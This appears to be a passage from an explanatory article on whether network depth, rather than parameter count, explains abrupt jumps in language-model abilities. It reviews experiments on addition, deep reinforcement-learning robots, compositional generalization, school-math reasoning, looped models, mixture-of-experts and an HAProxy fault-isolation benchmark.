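Zhao and colleagues measured these probabilities by training 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote the answer backwards and had hints that showed which digits belonged together. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. Average accuracy rose fairly gradually with network size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

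They then replaced accuracy with a smooth measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. The two groups remained, which Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation would not predict. In a similar test on counting, with the same data and settings, one random seed produced a sudden jump as the networks grew, while another produced an almost straight line.

The addition experiment also shows something close to a depth threshold. One-layer networks never succeeded on the 40-digit sums at any width tried, although they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. With the width fixed, highly accurate networks first appeared at three layers, and the share of successful runs grew gradually beyond that depth. A minimum depth can therefore be well below the size at which most runs succeed, and a graph with one run per size would tend to overestimate it.

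This threshold concerns whether training finds a method that works on longer numbers. It does not show that two layers are too few to add 40-digit numbers. Even the smallest GPT-3 has 12 layers, so a three-layer minimum would not explain a jump in ability between 32 and 96 layers.

Chance also affects when ordinary language models gain abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times during training, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task relies on. A model's depth does not change during training, so added layers can't have caused these jumps.

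### Depth thresholds in simulated robots

The clearest reports of jumps at particular depths come from outside language models. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to control simulated robots, which learned by trial and error to reach a given place or move an object to it. Networks for such tasks usually have two to five layers, but these had up to 1,024. Each layer was a single matrix multiplication followed by normalisation and a nonlinear function. This is much simpler than a transformer layer, so the layer counts are not directly comparable.

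Networks with up to 64 layers did two to five times better than four-layer networks at moving objects with a robot arm, more than 20 times better in long mazes, and more than 50 times better at some tasks with a humanoid robot. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as eight layers in one maze. The humanoid fell over or threw itself towards its target with four layers, but walked upright with 16. In a maze with a wall in the way, it still collapsed with 64 layers, but learned to vault over the wall with 256.

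Greater width did not make up for having fewer layers. A network with eight layers of width 256 beat one with four layers of width 2,048 on all three tasks in the comparison, even though the wider network had about 35 million parameters and the deeper one had fewer than two million. The deeper network's count must be below two million because a network with 32 layers of the same width has about two million.

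Part of the benefit came from better training data, because a robot that moves better also explores more. To separate this from depth's effect on learning, Wang and colleagues let one network collect all the experience and trained a deep and a shallow network on it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. On data collected in advance, more depth hardly helped, and networks with four layers often did best.

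The scoring may also have made the jumps sharper. The researchers counted how many of 1,000 time steps the robot spent near its goal, so a robot that got halfway there and stopped scored no better than one that fell over at the start.

It is also unclear whether the deeper networks succeeded because they could take more serial steps. The network runs again for every movement, so each forward pass has to compute only the next movement, even when the route through the maze is long. In one maze, a four-layer network judged positions by their straight-line distance from the goal and ignored the walls, while a 64-layer network took the layout into account. This shows that the deeper network learned a better representation of the maze, but it doesn't show how many serial steps the network used to compute that representation.

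### Why mixed tests blur a threshold

Many benchmarks contain questions of different lengths, which can hide a depth threshold even if every question has one. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions with one link, two links and so on up to ten, and a network gets a question right if it has enough layers for it and wrong otherwise. The table shows the network's score if each layer after the first follows one link, and its score if it uses doubling.

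| Layers | One link per layer | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 40% | 100% |
| 8 | 70% | 100% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% |

If a model can follow one more link with each added layer, its score on a mixed benchmark rises in a straight line, even though each type of question has a sharp threshold. If the number of links doubles with each layer, the rise is steeper but still spread over several layers. Differences between training runs would smooth it further. A smooth curve on a mixed benchmark therefore doesn't rule out depth thresholds for individual questions.

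Large gaps in depth between models can instead produce a sudden jump in the score. If a series goes from two layers to 12, the nine remaining thresholds all fall in that gap and the score rises from 10% to 100%. In a series that starts at 12 layers, as GPT-3 does, every model would score 100%. To find a depth threshold, researchers would need to test each question length separately and add only a few layers at a time.

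### How to recognise a depth threshold

If depth causes a jump in ability, changing the depth at a fixed parameter count should change the size at which the jump occurs. Suppose three-digit addition needed more than 32 layers. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 has 32 layers, so it could not learn the task. A network with 40 layers of width 3,660 has about as many parameters, by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, but should be able to learn it. A network with 32 layers of width 5,750 would match the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 in size but should fail. If the two networks of each size did equally well, depth would not be the cause. OpenAI's GPT-3 series contains neither of these alternative networks.

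Such a comparison would need several runs of each network and plenty of training data. Otherwise, the deeper network might perform better only because it learned more from the same data or had a favorable random seed. The best run matters more than the average because a single success shows that a network has enough layers.

A jump caused by depth should also appear under smooth scoring. If a network has too few layers to reach the end of a chain, it should give the right answer about as much probability as the other plausible answers, and that probability should rise sharply once the network has enough layers. GPT-3's addition does not fit this pattern, because the loss on the correct answer fell smoothly. Jumps that appear under smooth scoring can also have causes other than depth. Zhao and colleagues found some that came from random variation between runs, and Du and colleagues found some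 that followed the training loss.

Finally, written steps should remove a depth threshold. A shallow network that fails in a single pass should succeed when it writes out the intermediate results, if it can carry out each step correctly. Such a success is not conclusive on its own either, because written steps also make a method easier to learn. They can therefore help a network that already had enough layers, as they did in the star-graph experiments of Xu and colleagues.

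The task of combining a long list of rearrangements of five objects comes closest to meeting all three conditions. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, extra layers helped far more than extra width. In experiments by He and colleagues, four-layer networks could solve much longer lists when they wrote out the running result. Neither group varied depth at an exactly fixed parameter count, and both measured accuracy, so a test with a smooth score is still missing.

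## Whether parameter count predicts the thresholds

Within one series of models trained the same way, parameter count predicts fairly well when an ability appears, but it predicts poorly across series. Llama 3 8B and the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 are close in size and both have 32 layers. On tests of three-digit addition, Llama got every sum right and GPT-3 got 0.9% right.

Baeumel and colleagues tested Llama only on sums without carries, while about 330 of GPT-3's 2,000 sums (17%) had none. This difference explains little of the gap. GPT-3 solved 18 sums in total, so even if none of those had carries, it solved only about 5% of the sums without carries. The prompts also favoured GPT-3, because its prompt included 50 solved examples and Llama's included one.

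The models differ much more in their training. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. The two models also split numbers into tokens differently. This comparison can't separate the effect of training data from that of tokenization, but Llama is not an isolated case, since OLMo 2 7B got 99% of the sums without carries right. Three-digit addition begins to work at 13 billion parameters in the GPT-3 series, but that threshold holds only for models trained as OpenAI trained them in 2020.

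### Trading width for depth

In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) varied network depth while holding the parameter count fixed at 41 million, 134 million or 374 million. As they added layers, they made the feed-forward part of each layer narrower and left the attention part unchanged.

Shrinking the feed-forward part to keep the parameter count fixed can offset only a limited number of added layers. In a standard layer, attention has four of every 12 weights and the feed-forward part has the other eight. Doubling the number of layers halves the weights available to each, from 12 to six. Attention still takes four, so the feed-forward part shrinks from eight to two and becomes only as wide as the vector it works on. Tripling the number of layers would leave it with nothing. Petty and colleagues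 found that performance began to fall once the feed-forward part became narrower than that vector.

Every network was trained on about 131 billion tokens of web text and then measured for perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss.

| Parameters | Depth with the lowest perplexity | Perplexity of a one-layer network, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 5 layers | 1.59 times |
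| 134 million | 12 layers | 1.86 times |
| 374 million | 24 layers | 1.99 times |

Most of the improvement came from the first few layers. Adding a second layer helped a lot at every size, and going from two to four helped much less.

The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on four language tasks. One of these, COGS, involves translating sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical notation. The test sentences use familiar words in new roles or combine familiar structures in new ways, such as nesting clauses more deeply than in training. Accuracy stopped improving at four to six layers on COGS, and at two to four layers on a version with simpler notation and on a task that involves turning questions about US geography into database queries.

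These depths were about the same at all three sizes, so a ninefold increase in parameters did not reduce the number of layers the tasks required. We would expect this if the thresholds depended on depth and not on size. But the two versions of COGS express the same linguistic phenomena, so part of the difference must come from the form in which the network has to write its answer. Networks that reached the threshold also did not necessarily solve the task. Even the deepest of the largest networks systematically failed on the new sentence structures, and extra layers helped mainly with familiar words in new roles.

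### School mathematics with four to 20 layers

Depth had a larger effect on arithmetic word problems. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of each school. They shuffled the sentences, used arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the calculations easy, and trained networks from scratch to write out full solutions.

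The networks fall into two size groups, with roughly 80 to 90 million and 165 to 180 million parameters by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. Within each group, deeper networks are narrower. The table shows average accuracy over 26 sets of test problems, many of them longer than any in training.

| Layers | Smaller networks | Larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.2% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 90.3% | 91.3% |
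| 12 | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| 16 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.7% |

Going from four layers to eight raised accuracy by 18 points in the smaller group and 23 in the larger. Doubling the parameters at a fixed depth never raised accuracy by more than 2.5 points, and slightly lowered it for the four-layer network. A 20-layer network of width 576 did far better than a four-layer network of width 1,920, which has more than twice as many parameters.

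The gap was widest on long problems. Some of the networks were trained on problems with up to 21 operations. On a mixture of such problems, which included many easy ones, the wide four-layer network scored 97.0% and the narrow 20-layer one scored 100%. On problems with exactly 21 operations, they scored 71.7% and 99.8%. On problems with 32 operations, more than in any training problem, they scored 27.3% and 87.4%.

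Depth mattered even though the networks wrote out their steps, because the solutions they learned from contain only the quantities needed for the answer. Suppose the question asks for the number of pens, which depends on the number of bags, which depends on the number of classrooms. The network has to trace the chain back to the classrooms before it can write its first line, and it has to leave out any quantity the answer doesn't depend on.

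Ye and colleagues used probes to test whether each layer's output encoded which quantities were needed to answer the question. Probes on early layers were accurate for quantities close to the question, and probes on later layers were also accurate for more distant ones. So the networks seem to trace the dependencies back layer by layer. The researchers add that t steps of planning do not require t layers, because a single layer may carry out several steps, perhaps less accurately. They also note that a network would need less depth if its training solutions spelled out the planning.

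### How the average loss can hide this

Ye and colleagues think that Kaplan and colleagues' comparison of six-layer and 48-layer networks did not reveal the effect of depth because mathematical reasoning makes up only a tiny fraction of ordinary training text. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with Ye and colleagues' four-layer network, whose failures on long problems barely affected its score on the easy mixture.

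The result also depends on which depths are compared. Petty and colleagues found the steepest gains between one and four layers, so a comparison that starts at six layers misses them.

Petty and colleagues tested whether networks with the same loss have the same abilities. They noted the perplexity that a shallow network with 134 million parameters had reached by the end of training. For each deeper network of the same size, they took the checkpoint that matched this perplexity and fine-tuned it on COGS. Generalization still improved with depth, up to about six layers. They did only one run for each depth, so small differences could be chance.

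The link that Du and colleagues found between loss and ability therefore seems to weaken when models differ in shape.

### When more layers stop helping

Studies from 2026 have extended these comparisons to larger networks. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two models that each have 1.01 billion parameters, excluding the embedding table. The 36-layer model consistently performed better than the wider nine-layer model. Both needed the same amount of computation, but the deeper one needed more memory during training. Nine layers is very shallow for a model of this size, and the report does not establish the depth at which the benefit ends.

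In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) argue that developers usually make models too deep and narrow. They found that a 64-layer model of width 2,816 had a higher loss (2.417) than a 32-layer model of width 4,096 (2.298). Their explanation is that the training signal weakens as it travels back through the layers, so the earliest layers of a deep, narrow network learn poorly.

The paper gives the size of the deeper model as 6.38 billion parameters in some places and 7.08 billion in others. The layer count, width and vocabulary size imply the lower figure, so the deeper model was about 7% smaller than the shallower model, which had 6.86 billion. This would explain only a small part of the difference in loss.

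Fahim and Karim also calculate a critical depth beyond which more layers do harm:

critical depth ≈ 2.43 × ln(width).

By this formula, GPT-3 should have had about 23 layers instead of 96. But the formula does not fit the study's larger models. The best model with about three billion parameters had 40 layers and a width of 2,432, while the formula gives 19 layers. Each model was also trained only once, with the same peak learning rate. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work showing that training methods adapted to depth can change how efficient deep models are, so a better-tuned 64-layer model might have closed the gap.

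Still, other researchers have found a similar pattern at smaller sizes. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares networks with about 374 million and 778 million parameters and between 16 and 64 layers. At both sizes, standard transformers had the lowest loss with 24 layers. Too much depth hurt the larger network less: with 64 layers, its loss was 0.035 higher than at 24 layers, compared with 0.076 higher for the smaller network.

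All these penalties are averages over ordinary text, so a network slightly deeper than the ideal for predicting text might still follow longer chains of reasoning steps than one with the ideal depth.

On some tasks, a network's shape matters so much that no single curve for parameter count fits the results. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) trained 12 transformers of different depths and widths to find short routes between many stops, and found that parameter count alone predicted their performance poorly. Doubling the parameters by adding layers roughly halved the gap between the network's routes and the best possible ones. Adding width instead narrowed the gap less.

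### Layer counts of released models

Developers usually make models deeper and wider together, so parameter count can look like a good predictor of the thresholds. The table lists models in order of size.

| Model | Parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 2.6 billion | 48, run four times |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 22, run twice |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 32 |
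| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 62 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 64 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 80 |
| GPT-3 175B | 175 billion | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 126 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 118 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 61 |

From GPT-3 6.7B to Llama 3.1 405B, parameter count grows about 60-fold and layer count about fourfold. Parameter count is proportional to depth times the square of width, so if depth and width grow at the same rate, depth grows as the cube root of parameter count, which is close to the increase seen here. Among such models, a task that needed twice as many layers would first appear at about eight times as many parameters. A graph of accuracy against parameter count would then show a threshold, even though the task required a minimum number of layers.

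Parameter count and depth do not match at either end of the table. PaLM, a 2022 model from Google, is larger than Llama 3.1 405B but has fewer layers. DeepSeek-V3 is the largest model listed and has one fewer layer than Gemma 3 27B. In Ouro, the smallest, each token passes through 192 layers, more than in any other model listed.

Developers don't choose these numbers with reasoning steps in mind. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* explains that OpenAI picked the exact shapes of the GPT-3 models so they would run efficiently across its processors.

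### Whether models use their later layers

A larger number of layers helps with long chains only if the later layers build on the results of earlier ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts found no sign of this on multi-hop questions in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using whole benchmarks. A model made effective use of about the same share of its layers when choosing the ending of an everyday story as when solving school or competition mathematics problems. That share was also no larger in models that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of thought than in the models they were based on.

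This is weaker evidence than it seems. A competition problem is harder overall than a school problem, but a model that writes out its solution can handle the extra difficulty by writing more tokens. Each forward pass may be no harder than before, in which case there is no reason to expect the model to use more layers.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) controlled the number of steps more closely and found a different result. It used short family stories in which the model has to work out how two people are related through a chain of relatives. For longer chains, models generally used more of their depth to combine information from different tokens. Some also reached plausible answers in earlier layers when the story was easy.

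Fine-tuning made the pattern clearer, especially when it was free to change the model's general language ability. Models fine-tuned this way used substantially more of their layers for the task than models in which the researchers made small changes to the attention weights alone. The paper suggests that ordinary models need some layers for other work, such as assembling words from tokens in the early layers. If so, not all of a model's layers are available for a chain, and the number that are depends on training as well as design.

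### Running the same layers again

Looped models test depth more cleanly, because running the layers again adds no parameters. *SanSi* (2026) describes a looped model and compares it with Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model with three times as many parameters. Both were trained on puzzles with up to eight dependent steps, mixed with an equal number of irrelevant steps, and then tested on puzzles with up to 16 dependent steps. A model passed at a given number of dependent steps if it was right at least 75% of the time at that number and at every smaller number.

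| Model | Loops | Steps on "liar chains" |
|---|---|---|
| SanSi | 1 | 3 |
| SanSi | 2 | 6 |
| SanSi | 4 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | none | 3 |

Each loop added about three steps, so the number of steps the model could handle grew roughly in proportion to its depth and did not double with each loop. On a second kind of puzzle, in which objects change places, SanSi managed two steps after one loop and nine after eight.

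SanSi reached 11 steps, three more than the longest puzzle in its training. Qwen3.5-4B stayed at chance on lengths it had not trained on, even with four times as much training. Weight sharing may explain this difference better than depth does. A looped model uses the same weights on every pass, so once it has learned to take one more step, it can repeat that step. An ordinary model has to learn the step separately in each layer, which may also be why Xu and colleagues' models often stopped too soon on longer branches.

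A looped model can also determine how many loops to run. With the exit mechanism from the Ouro models, the average number of loops on liar chains rose from 3.6 for one step to 6.5 for eight steps and 7.7 for 16, so it roughly doubled while the number of steps grew 16-fold.

The extra depth helped mainly on the chain puzzles. SanSi beat Qwen3.5-4B by more than 20 points on them but trailed it by 1.8 points on a broad mixture of tasks. The two models differ in other ways besides looping, so the comparison doesn't measure exactly how much the loops contributed.

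Running more loops also helps models combine stored facts, up to a point. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* trained looped models from scratch to combine facts held in their weights, which ordinary transformers do poorly. The models first memorised the training questions and only later learned a method that worked on new ones. Running more loops after training let them follow longer chains of facts than they had trained on. But on the most complex questions, too many loops made the answers worse, an effect the paper calls "latent overthinking".

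For predicting ordinary text, looping mainly reduces the increase in loss from too much depth. The looped design in *Loopback Transformer* passes twice through a shared stack that has only 56–58% as many parameters as the layers of a standard model. At 16 layers, its loss was almost the same as the standard model's. At 64 layers and the 374-million-parameter scale, its loss was 0.073 lower. This nearly cancels the standard model's 0.076 penalty for being too deep, but the loss is still no better than a 24-layer standard model's.

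### Adding parameters without adding layers

Adding more feed-forward networks, called experts, to each layer of a mixture-of-experts model increases the number of parameters but not the length of the path through the network. Developers therefore report both the total number of parameters and the number active for any one token.

We expect the additional parameters in a mixture-of-experts model to help most with knowledge. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which the number of facts a network could store and retrieve depended only on its size, even with as few as two layers. In their own experiments, following a chain of dependencies required depth, which adding experts does not provide. But a model with more facts in each layer might find the next link of a chain sooner, so the additional parameters probably help somewhat with following chains too.

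If total and active parameter counts can differ by a factor of ten, a threshold stated in parameters has to be labeled as one or the other. A 2026 test of server management shows that this choice can matter a lot.

### A threshold near three billion parameters

In *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, Chauhan and Pendyala (2026) tested whether language models can manage the traffic that a large website spreads over several servers. They ran three to nine servers and made every third one return an error for 5% of requests. Every ten seconds for ten minutes, a model read the servers' error rates and could send a server less traffic or take it out of service.

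One study tested 15 models with openly available weights. The better models each cut the errors visitors saw by about 88%. The weaker ones were unreliable, and some did harm. In one run, a two-billion-parameter model left visitors with nearly eight times as many errors as they would have seen without it.

Chauhan and Pendyala place the threshold near three billion active parameters and name two exceptions. Gemma 4 E2B succeeds with two billion, and Granite 4.0 Micro fails with three. The score in the table has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of faulty servers that the model removed with the share of removed servers that were faulty.

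| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 0.667 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 billion | 2 billion | 0.811 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 3 billion | 3 billion | 0.800 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 0.984 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 1.000 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2 billion | 5 billion | 0.984 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.6 billion | 20.9 billion | 0.921 |
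| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 3 billion | 30 billion | 0.877 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 3 billion | 35 billion | 0.968 |

Both exceptions disappear if we count total parameters instead. Every model with three billion or fewer failed, and every model with four billion or more succeeded, including those left out of the table. But more total parameters did not help beyond that point. Qwen3 4B did better than Qwen3 30B-A3B, which has more than seven times as many total parameters but fewer active ones.

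Fifteen models are too few to decide between the two rules. Granite 4.0 Micro was the only one with between two and four billion total parameters, and the test included no larger model from its family. It may therefore have failed because of how IBM trained the Granite models rather than because of their size. Gemma 4 E2B could likewise have succeeded because of Google's training.

The threshold also depends on the scoring. A faulty server counted as found if the model took it out of service at any time, even if it later put the server back. In 149 of the 224 runs, the model removed all the faulty servers and no others at some point during the run. In 83 of those, it had changed its decision by the end. A score based on the final state would rate many of the successful models lower and might move the threshold or make it less sharp.

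The models are unlikely to have failed because they had too few layers. Their instructions were to find any server with an error rate above zero and move traffic away from it, which takes very few serial steps. The weak models failed in different ways. Granite 4.0 350M never removed a server, and Qwen3 1.7B removed only faulty ones but missed half of them. Qwen3.5 2B and Granite 4.0 Micro found nearly all the faulty servers but also removed healthy ones.
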